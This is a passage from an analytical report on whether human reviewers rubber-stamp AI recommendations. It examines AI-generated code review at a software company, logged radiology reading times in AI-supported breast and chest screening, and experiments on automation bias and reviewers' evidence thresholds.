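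Meta made a more direct comparison in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), saying that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against content that breaks its rules. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. The comparison is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the human reviewers had. If they worked to a target like Sama's, the target may have caused some of their mistakes.

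None of these sources pairs the time a moderator took with whether the decision was correct. The Indian research comes closest, because it describes how a quota might cause errors, but it does not give an error rate at 20 seconds or at 60. Platforms that log handling times and audit decisions could make the comparison. They would have to compare posts of similar difficulty, because hard posts take longer and also produce more mistakes, which can make slow decisions look less accurate than fast ones.

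### When the quota falls on the author

Software companies can put reviewers under pressure without giving them a target. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before the company merges them into the main code. When an AI tool has written the edits, the pull request is in effect a machine recommendation.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 requests per active developer per month, or 2.09 times the baseline. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the paper estimates that the part of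 the rise linked to AI use was about 1.5 times.

The number of requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
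| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of reviews with comments fell, but by a rough calculation their number rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. This fits the finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept up the same amount of visible scrutiny and approved the extra requests without comment.

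About half of all requests were already approved without comment before the mandate, so AI did not start the practice. Such an approval also does not prove rubber-stamping. The share of requests that nobody reviewed changed more sharply, rising from about one in nine to nearly one in three.

Other companies show a weaker version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish code on GitHub. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of code-change requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell. That may mean reviewers paid less attention, but AI tools can also write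 longer code for the same job, which lowers the ratio by itself.

### Turnaround and reading time

He and colleagues measured the time from the first human review to the merge, which includes nights, meetings and waiting for the author to reply, as well as time spent reading. Among requests of similar size from the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer and received about 9% more comments. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more, though a longer wait in the queue would also increase the time.

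By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that open-source projects merged AI agents' pull requests faster than people's, and suggests that the agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. That could explain the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found quicker turnaround in open-source projects when people worked with AI, but most of those requests closed with no explicit review, so the speed could also come from maintainers merging requests without reading them.

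At the company that He and colleagues studied, the time within which 90% of requests finished the whole process peaked at around 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For requests that received a commented review, the same figure was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because more requests were skipping the slow queue, but anyone who saw only that figure might think reviewers had become more efficient.

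### What flat revert rates can show

A revert is a request that undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all requests, whereas they should have become more common if reviewers had stopped catching serious faults. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so the extra fixes mostly reflect developers being busier overall.

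The result is evidence against the most alarming interpretation, that reviewers approved code that soon failed. It does not show that people scrutinised the code, because human review may have caught few such faults in the first place, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 4% of changes are faulty, and that developers notice half of those and revert half of the ones they notice, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers notice only a quarter of them, because fewer developers have read the code, the revert rate is still 1%, while the number of unnoticed faults per thousand changes rises from 20 to 60.

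Growth in output also lowers the measured revert rate, because the rate divides reverts of earlier changes by current output. If 1% of changes are reverted a month later and output grows 10% a month, the measured rate is 0.91%. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution and add that short-term measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

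An outside engineer could test a random sample of the approvals made without comments by reading each change with no time limit and counting the faults the reviewer should have caught. Doing the same for commented reviews of similar size and difficulty would show whether those changes were checked more carefully. The company would not need to know how long anyone had spent on a review.

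## Logged reading times in radiology departments

Hospitals can measure review time, which radiologists call "reading time", from software logs. The picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays scans, records when a radiologist opens an image and when they finish the report. Hospitals can also often learn whether the reading was right, because a missed cancer usually comes to light within a few years. Several studies have used such logs to see how AI software changes reading time.

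### Where the clock starts and stops

Studies measure reading time differently. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed chest X-rays at a South Korean hospital from opening the image to transcribing the report. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, did much the same at three Korean health screening centres. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, measured from the start of dictation to the first save of the report at a Swiss hospital, which leaves out any time spent looking before speaking. For English breast screening, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the time of each decision, so a reading time is in effect the time since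 the reader's previous decision.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Times discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Radiologist opens the X-ray | Same radiologist transcribes the report | Over 51 seconds |
| Kim and colleagues | Radiologist opens the case | Radiologist closes the report | Over 2 minutes |
| Sexauer and Bestler | Dictation begins | Radiologist first saves the report | Extremes, by a statistical model |
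| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | Reader's previous decision | Reader's decision on this woman | Over 10 minutes, and some zeros |

A telephone call can shorten the recorded time as well as lengthen it. If the radiologist saves the unfinished report before taking the call, the clock stops early and the rest of the work goes unrecorded. Calls are common. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* cites an analysis that counted one interruption every 12.1 minutes in regular hours. In its own experiment, interrupted radiologists took longer because they forgot which parts of the scan they had already searched. Subtracting the length of the call from the recorded time would not remove that extra searching. It is also not always clear when an interruption begins. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, several radiologists kept studying the scan while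 they listened to a phone message.

When a reviewer opens several cases at once, a log of the gaps between decisions records too little time for most of them, as in the earlier example of twenty files. A log that times each case from opening to closing overstates the reading time. If a radiologist opens three scans at 9.00 and finishes all three reports at 9.15, it records 45 minutes of reading, though only 15 minutes passed.

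In the raw Swiss log of about 45,600 head scans, the median reading time was 9 minutes and the mean was 27. Two radiologists who timed themselves and left out interruptions averaged 15 minutes, so the raw median looks too short and the raw mean too long. Sexauer and Bestler corrected the log by assuming that true reading times follow a bell curve, and got 16 minutes. That is close to the hand-timed average, but the corrected times have a standard deviation of 31 minutes. A bell curve that wide would put about three in ten reports below zero minutes, so the close match may be a coincidence.

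Most studies discard long reading times. Kim and colleagues dropped 7.5% of theirs. Five were missing, and the other 474 were over two minutes, which they took as a sign that something had interrupted the radiologist. Shin and colleagues dropped nearly 12%, using a standard rule based on the middle half of the times, which ran from 6 to 24 seconds. The rule discards any time that falls outside that range by more than one and a half times its width. It therefore removed times over 51 seconds but could not remove short ones, because the lower cutoff was minus 21 seconds. That suits a study of workload, but anyone looking for rubber-stamping would want to know what happened in the quarter of readings that took 6 seconds or less, and whether the radiologist had already looked at the image somewhere else.

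### Breast screening in Germany

The PRAIM study is the largest comparison of AI-supported and ordinary reading (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read four breast X-rays of each woman. If either saw something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

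The AI software made two kinds of recommendation. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before they opened the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert, called the safety net, only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The alert marked the region that looked wrong. The software made no recommendation for the remaining examinations.

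The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 for those with no tag and 99 for those with a safety-net alert. The last figure presumably includes both the first reading and the second look that the alert prompted. Each examination had four images, so in half of the normal-tagged readings the radiologist spent an average of four seconds or less per image. The means were much longer, at 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 for all others, so some readings lasted minutes or a radiologist left them open.

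Eisemann and colleagues could log reading times only in the AI viewer, the program that displayed the tags. Nobody knows how long the radiologists took over similar images in their usual software, so the log does not show that the tags made them faster. Normal-looking breasts may be quick to read even without a tag.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, 204 were found after a radiologist accepted a safety-net alert. Total detection could therefore rise even if radiologists were missing more cancers among the examinations tagged normal.

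### How the choice of viewer muddied the comparison

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software, and the normal tag could influence that decision. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which could present them one after another for quick reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because it was easier to discuss a suspicious case at the conference if everyone had marked it in the same program.

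As a result, the AI group contained more easy examinations, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group. This made AI support look worse at finding cancer than it was. The journal version of the study, posted online as *PRAIM Studie*, includes a sensitivity calculation. If radiologists used the AI viewer for 61.7% of one kind of examination and 66.8% of another, the detection rates would differ by 13.6% even if AI had no effect.

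Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on which radiologists had read the images. Before weighting, the AI group had a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0 in the control group, and a higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. The claim that AI found more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the weighting. A check in which the method should have found no effect found almost none (0.8%), which is reassuring. But the weights account for the tag and not for anything a radiologist noticed in the images. If a radiologist opened a normal-tagged examination, saw a shadow and moved to the other program to enlarge it, any cancer found would count for the control group.

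The 30-second median for untagged examinations includes only radiologists who stayed in the AI viewer to read them, so the two medians may come from partly different groups of radiologists.

Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study and helped to design it and interpret the data, and three of its employees are co-authors. Eisemann, an epidemiologist at the University of Lübeck, ran the analysis with a colleague. The anonymised data are public.

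### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Shin and colleagues compared reading times for chest X-rays with and without AI. At their hospital, the AI software gives every X-ray an abnormality score and treats scores below 15% as no finding. The hospital hid the scores from 11 experienced radiologists in September and November 2021 and showed them in October and December. Across 18,680 X-rays, the radiologists averaged 13.3 seconds per X-ray with AI and 14.8 without it.

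| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI found nothing | 10.8 s | 13.1 s |
| AI found something | 18.6 s | 18.4 s |

All of the time saved came from images on which the AI found nothing. Some of the difference probably reflects case mix, because 37.4% of the X-rays in the AI months had a finding, compared with 44.5% in the other months. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have used the visible scores to pick out the easy X-rays. Images with a finding took about 5.4 seconds longer even without AI, so the change in case mix would by itself account for roughly 0.4 of the 1.5 seconds saved.

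*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a review, puts the saving at about 7.8 hours over the 18,680 X-rays, which is what radiologists would have saved if they had read all of them with AI. They read 9,109 that way, saving 3.8 hours, or about 20 minutes per radiologist over two months. Shin and colleagues did not check the reports against later scans, so their log cannot show whether the faster readings were correct.

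Kim and colleagues found the opposite. At their three health screening centres, the median reading time rose from 14 seconds in November 2019, before the software arrived, to 19 seconds in August 2020. They thought longer times were inevitable because radiologists had to open the AI's result as an extra image. If so, the extra five seconds were partly spent clicking and do not show closer scrutiny. The radiologists in the later study also opened an extra image, but they could see the score in their list of cases beforehand and had used the software for more than a year.

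Kim and colleagues report that AI lengthened readings of normal X-rays by 0.2 seconds and shortened readings of abnormal ones by the same amount. A change that small could not raise the median reading time by five seconds when about nine in ten X-rays were normal. The figures look like coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that with AI, normal X-rays took about 22% longer and abnormal ones about 15% less time. If so, the slowest of the three radiologists took more than four times as long as the fastest to read X-rays of the same category. They worked at different centres, so local software or habits may explain part of this gap, but the gap is far larger than any effect of AI in either study.

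### What twenty seconds is enough for

B. reported 20 seconds for each target in Gaza. That would be an unremarkable time for reading a chest X-ray, and quick but not rare for a set of breast X-rays. In English breast screening without AI, 360 qualified readers took a median of 36 seconds per woman across about 1.07 million women. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, gives 30 to 60 seconds per examination.

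Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women in the English study, and another 2,046 developed symptoms and were diagnosed within three years, so screening caught about 81% of the known cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that readers sped up as they worked, from a mean of 73.7 seconds at the start of a session to 55.1 by the 200th woman. Their cancer detection did not fall measurably, and the share of women they wanted to recall dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%. In a similar study in Norway, readers also sped up, but they found slightly fewer cancers as they went on, and the researchers attributed 17% of that drop to speed.

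Radiologists can work this quickly because most of the evidence is in front of them and they have seen many similar images. Readers in England must examine the X-rays of at least 5,000 women a year. Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, and then know where to look. A word count gives a minimum check time for a letter but not for an image, so a critic has to ask how often readers working at that speed miss something.

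Review time means little unless one knows which errors the reviewer could have found. B.'s check could not have caught most of the machine's mistakes at any speed, and a radiologist would have much the same problem with an X-ray that the hospital had filed under the wrong patient's name. The screening figures also come from a system in which a second reader examines the same images and can stop an error before it does harm. A cancer registry then reports what both readers missed, which lets the programme find out how many errors it makes.

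Nair, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiologist Productivity with Artificial Intelligence in Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*, repeat an estimate that radiologists must interpret one image every three to four seconds through an eight-hour day to keep up. This figure is an average inferred from workload, not a logged reading time. It is also per image, so an MRI examination with 1,000 images would get about an hour at that rate.

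### Faster reading after a "normal" tag

Radiologists often reject AI alerts, and they can do so quickly. In PRAIM, they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. In Kim's study, radiologists reported a normal chest in 343 of the roughly 620 X-rays that the software flagged. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, senior readers reviewed 1,345 AI-flagged examinations again and recalled 55 women. They reviewed about 90% of these examinations at least as fast as a routine reading, and spent less time on those they dismissed than on those they recalled. A short review time in that study often meant that the reader had rejected the AI's recommendation.

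Rubber-stamping is harder to detect when the machine finds nothing wrong, because the machine is then nearly always right. Shorter reading times do not prove rubber-stamping, because radiologists have a good reason to read these examinations faster. In PRAIM, they found cancer in 0.17 per 1,000 examinations tagged normal and in 14 per 1,000 of the others, about 80 times the rate. A radiologist who gave the normal-tagged examinations as much time as the others would spend much of the day searching images with almost nothing to find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model of visual search in which, when a target is rare, experts stop looking sooner and want more evidence before raising an alarm.

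Automation bias would produce the same times, because a radiologist who sees the normal tag, expects to find nothing and stops looking too early is also quick. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the normal tag may exploit automation bias, which could help keep recalls down. The two explanations can be told apart only on the few examinations that the AI has wrongly tagged, where a radiologist with automation bias will miss a visible lump more often than one who is allocating attention sensibly.

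PRAIM has some data on those examinations, because the software also tagged the control group's images without showing the tags to the radiologists.

| Examinations the AI tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

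The first rates are evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping, because radiologists sent normal-tagged examinations to the conference as often when the tags were displayed as when they were not. However, in 59% of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other, who saw no tag, could have made the referral. A stricter test would include only the 107,769 women whose radiologists both used the viewer.

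However, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations, when they would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in fifteen. Readers' choice of viewer may also have moved some of these cancers into the control group. The shortfall is a reason for further study, but it does not prove that the tags made anyone careless.

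### Counting the cancers that everyone missed

The count of detected cancers leaves out any that the AI and both radiologists missed. These emerge later as interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show them. If the tags encourage radiologists to stop looking too soon, interval cancers should be more common when the radiologist could see a normal tag than when the software hid it.

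An interval cancer does not prove that the reader was careless. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists judged that 31% of the cancers had been visible and might have been missed, and that the other 69% had left no sign a person could see. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), reviewers classed 17% of 46 cases as plain misses, 41% as invisible at the time, and the rest as having minimal signs. Only the visible cancers can count against the reader, and whoever sorts the cancers should not know whether the AI had tagged the images.

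A Swedish randomised trial is partly reassuring. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), an epocrates summary for doctors, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, among about 106,000 women. The ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support could have cut interval cancers by about a third or raised them by nearly a fifth. The result covers the whole screening process, so it could hide extra misses among low-risk images if AI helped radiologists find more cancers elsewhere.

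Reading times would be more useful with a comparison like Shin's. Without seeing any AI result, radiologists in that study took 13.1 seconds over X-rays on which the AI had detected nothing and 18.4 over the others. When they could see the result, the times were 10.8 and 18.6 seconds. The gap grew from 5.4 seconds to 7.8, so about two-thirds of the larger gap was there without the AI result. The gap between 16 and 30 seconds in breast screening has no such baseline, but a hospital could get one by hiding the tag on a random sample of examinations.

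Hiding tags would reveal missed cancers slowly, because 10,000 normal-tagged examinations would yield only about two at the control group's rate. A hospital could get results sooner by adding old examinations with confirmed, visible cancers to the list, tagging them as normal, and recording how long each radiologist looked and what the radiologist decided. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding simulated weapons to X-ray images.

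## Experiments that set reading time against errors

To find out whether fast readers make more mistakes, researchers can time radiologists as they read old scans whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. Because the researchers already know the right answer for every scan, they can compare one person's errors at two speeds, or with and without AI advice, without waiting years for missed cancers to appear.

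These reader studies usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom a reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. Accepting a wrong "normal" from the software lowers a reader's sensitivity, and accepting a false alarm lowers specificity.

### Speed without AI

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, a doctor at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey, and her colleagues tested the speed–accuracy trade-off, the tendency of a person to make more errors when doing the same task faster. They found how long each of five qualified radiologists usually took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at their usual speed and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at their usual speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (about 27%).

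If each scan counts as an independent test, the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points, but the scans were not fully independent because only five radiologists read them. Four of the five did worse when hurried, which would happen about one time in five by chance if hurrying made no difference. The baseline times were also self-reported, not taken from a log. In an interview in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with scans like those of an ordinary working day.

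Even if the result is right, a short reading time is weaker evidence of an error than the share of misses made while hurrying suggests. The radiologists made 16 of their 22 major misses while hurrying, but at least 44 of the 60 hurried scans contained no major miss.

How much hurrying increases errors also depends on how much time the reader had to begin with. In laboratory experiments that limited how long a chest X-ray stayed on the screen, radiologists missed more cancers when they had a second or less than when they had four seconds or more. In some of these experiments, they did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. Even with no time limit, they sometimes missed subtle cancers.

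Larger studies of ordinary hospital work suggest that workload is a cause of errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes how Hanna and colleagues analyzed 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies between first and final reports when radiologists worked longer shifts or read more scans. Radiologists averaged 13 examinations an hour in shifts with an error and 11 in shifts without one. Part of that gap exists because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make at least one mistake.

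Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues matched each brain or spine scan that a radiologist had misread with up to two scans of the same type that the same radiologist had read correctly. According to Imaging Technology News' *New data suggests diagnostic errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer interpretation* (2023), errors were more likely when the interpretation took longer (an odds ratio of 1.18), when the shift was busier (1.27) and at weekends (1.69). Harder scans probably explain the longer times. Matching by type of scan doesn't control for difficulty, since one head scan may show nothing and the next a faint tumour. Interpretation time was also measured from the end of the previous report, so it included any break in between.

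Checking the fastest readings would have been the wrong way to find this department's errors. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital also found that reporting speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors (AuntMinnieEurope, *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 2020). Two American radiologists, Muroff and Berlin, have objected that many papers on the subject generalise from a few radiologists reading a few scans (summarised in Radiology Business, *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*). That is a fair criticism of Sokolovskaya's pilot, but the pilot assigned the reading speed, so difficult scans can't explain its result in the way they can explain Ivanovic's.

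### Speed with AI advice

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read breast X-rays from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had developed cancer. Two of them read each examination and two discussed any suspicious one, as in ordinary screening. Six weeks later they read the same images again, this time with a score and marks from commercial AI software. The readers timed themselves with a stopwatch from when the images appeared until they decided to flag or clear the examination.

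The mean time fell from 21 seconds to 13, a drop of 38%. After discussion, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The paper's summary reports these changes relative to the starting values, as a 7% fall and a 28% rise. Wrong decisions fell from 196 to 148 in total, but the readers missed 39 cancers that they had caught without AI and caught only 16 that they had missed without it. Chance would produce a split that uneven about three times in a thousand.

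The software flagged few images. It caught 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women, and the radiologists' results moved towards those figures. In the AI session, readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. In 57 of the withdrawals, the woman had cancer. Readers mostly deferred to the software where they were already unsure, since 161 of the withdrawn suspicions had scored 3 on a scale from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). The AI session always came second, so practice may account for some of the time saved. Some readers would have changed their minds on a second reading anyway, but ordinary inconsistency would not produce 168 withdrawals and only 6 additions.

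Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), a German group unconnected with the Korean study of chest X-rays, avoided the problem of order in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. In the first session they read some scans with AI marks and the rest without, and in the second they swapped. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The researchers first showed the readers five examples of correct marks to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

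The mean time fell from 179 seconds to 136. The three trainees, who had 6 to 12 months' experience of brain scans, caught every aneurysm with AI and only 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few scans chance could explain the fall (p = 0.20). There is stronger evidence that they followed false marks. They rated 19 of 30 falsely marked places as certainly harmless without AI, but only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these places with AI, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers judged 19 of the 30 places harmless both with and without AI.

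Reading with AI saved the trainees 28% of their time, the middle group 19% and the most experienced group 23%. A log of reading times would show much the same saving for a specialist who dismissed the false marks as for a trainee who followed them.

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested software from a company that employs some of them. Six radiologists read 258 ultrasound examinations, half of them showing cancer, and read them again with AI two weeks later. The reported median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3. Accuracy rose from 79% to 84%, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

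The halving of time came mostly from one reader, whose median dropped from 9 seconds to 3, while the others changed by less than a second. The 6-second figure is puzzling because the readers' separate results imply that fewer than half of the readings without AI lasted that long. It may be a median of averages for each case. The times also included drawing a box around the lesion. In the second session the software had already drawn a box for the reader to adjust, so part of the reduction may have come from less drawing.

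| | Breast X-rays | Brain aneurysms | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
| Readers | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Cases | 758, half with cancer | 20, half with a false AI mark | 258, half with cancer |
| Order | AI always second | Mixed in both sessions | AI always second |
| Time without and with AI | Mean 21 s, 13 s | Mean 179 s, 136 s | Median 6 s, 3 s |
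| Sensitivity without and with AI | 81%, 75% | 88%, 97% | 94%, 96% (not significant) |
| Specificity without and with AI | 67%, 86% | 79%, 79% | 64%, 72% (not significant) |

Reading time fell in every column, but the change in errors varied. Much of the difference probably comes from the software and the choice of cases. Al-Bazzaz's readers had software that rarely raised an alarm, and they raised fewer alarms themselves. Kim's trainees saw false marks on half of the scans and raised more alarms. The size of the time saving doesn't predict either result.

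Overall accuracy can also hide what happened when the machine was wrong. In the ultrasound study, the software alone misjudged 33 of the 258 cases. The paper's counts can be used to calculate accuracy separately for the cases the software got right and wrong.

| Cases | Correct readings without AI | Correct readings with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 225 that the software got right | 84% | 91% |
| 33 that the software got wrong | 45% | 36% |

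The gain on the 225 cases outweighed the loss on the 33, so accuracy rose overall. But the radiologists became worse on the cases where the software needed correcting. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), though it rests on 33 cases and on readers who may have remembered some of them.

The readers' times gave little indication of this. The radiologist who saved six seconds per case caught more cancers (97% instead of 91%) but cleared fewer harmless lesions (64% instead of 75%). Two others, who each saved about half a second, cleared about 20 percentage points more harmless lesions.

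### Where readers look

Reading time can stay the same even when AI changes how readers search an image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, used eye tracking, which records where readers look and for how long, to compare radiologists reading breast X-rays with and without AI. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI, they found more of the cancers without taking longer, according to Iversen (2025), in *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that with AI they spent more time on suspicious regions and less on the rest of the breast.

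That is an efficient way to search if the marks are right. If a radiologist spends 30 seconds on an examination, and marks from the software raise the time spent on one region from 10 seconds to 15, the time left for everything else falls from 20 seconds to 15. The radiologist then has a quarter less time to find a cancer elsewhere, but the logged time is still 30 seconds. The researchers raised the possibility of automation bias, because the marks could draw readers' eyes to the places the software flags as suspicious (AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*).

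To measure that risk, researchers have to show readers some wrong advice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine the effect of incorrect AI suggestions. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, set to 80% sensitivity and specificity. With only three readers, one person's habits can shift the average a good deal.

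People also stop looking when they still have time. In *Satisfaction of search*, participants had 30 seconds per picture to find semi-transparent faces hidden in forest scenes. They were less likely to find a faint face if the scene also contained an obvious one, largely because they stopped searching after the first find. Trained radiologists did the same. An AI mark might act like the obvious face and lead the reader to stop searching. But very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study tended to search more carefully for further aneurysms once they had found one.

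### How much evidence people ask for

Michaela Benk and Tim Miller designed the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to measure how recommendations change a person's standard of evidence. They showed 290 volunteers in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, and the AI's help was right 70% of the time. Some volunteers received a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation or a tool for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation, and a control group had no AI help.

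Volunteers who saw only a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per puzzle. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds but were not measurably more accurate.

To find out what else had changed, Benk and Miller used two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones. *Z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

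*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means that a person is better at telling real themes from false ones, and a higher *c* means that they want more evidence before saying yes. The groups did not differ significantly in *d′*, but *c* was lower than in the control group by 0.19 for people who saw only a recommendation and by 0.34 for those who also saw an explanation, which is meant to help people judge advice. Among people who explored the evidence with no recommendation, *c* was only 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. Volunteers who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their *c* shifted just as much.

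The same formulas help to explain the missed cancers in the breast X-ray study, where "yes" means recalling the woman. Without AI, the readers' *d′* was 1.33 and their *c* was −0.22. With AI, *d′* rose to 1.75 and *c* to 0.20. The readers had become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but they also wanted more evidence before recalling anyone, and the second change increased missed cancers by more than the first reduced them. The software alone had a *d′* of 2.25 and a *c* of 0.63, so the readers had moved towards it on both measures.

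Recommendations lowered the standard of evidence in the word puzzles and raised it in breast screening. Reading times do not show either shift. Whether a shift does harm depends on which kind of error is worse. In Benk and Miller's example of an analyst searching files for a suspect, a lower standard means more false accusations even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### Giving people more time

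People who took longer in the word puzzles kept a steadier standard of evidence, but they had also received different help, so the result doesn't show that the extra time caused the steadiness. Researchers have to assign review times to find out whether time itself prevents wrong acceptances.

Sokolovskaya assigned less reading time, and experiments that assign more have had less effect. When Wolfe and colleagues slowed people down in a non-medical search for rare targets, the error rate did not noticeably change. Extra searching can even add mistakes. Christensen and colleagues found that the abnormalities trainee radiologists reported late in a search were more often false than real.

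When people get AI advice, a delay may help more if they use the time to form their own view. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs they called cognitive forcing functions. One made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and another made them decide before seeing it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, which may make employers reluctant to adopt them.

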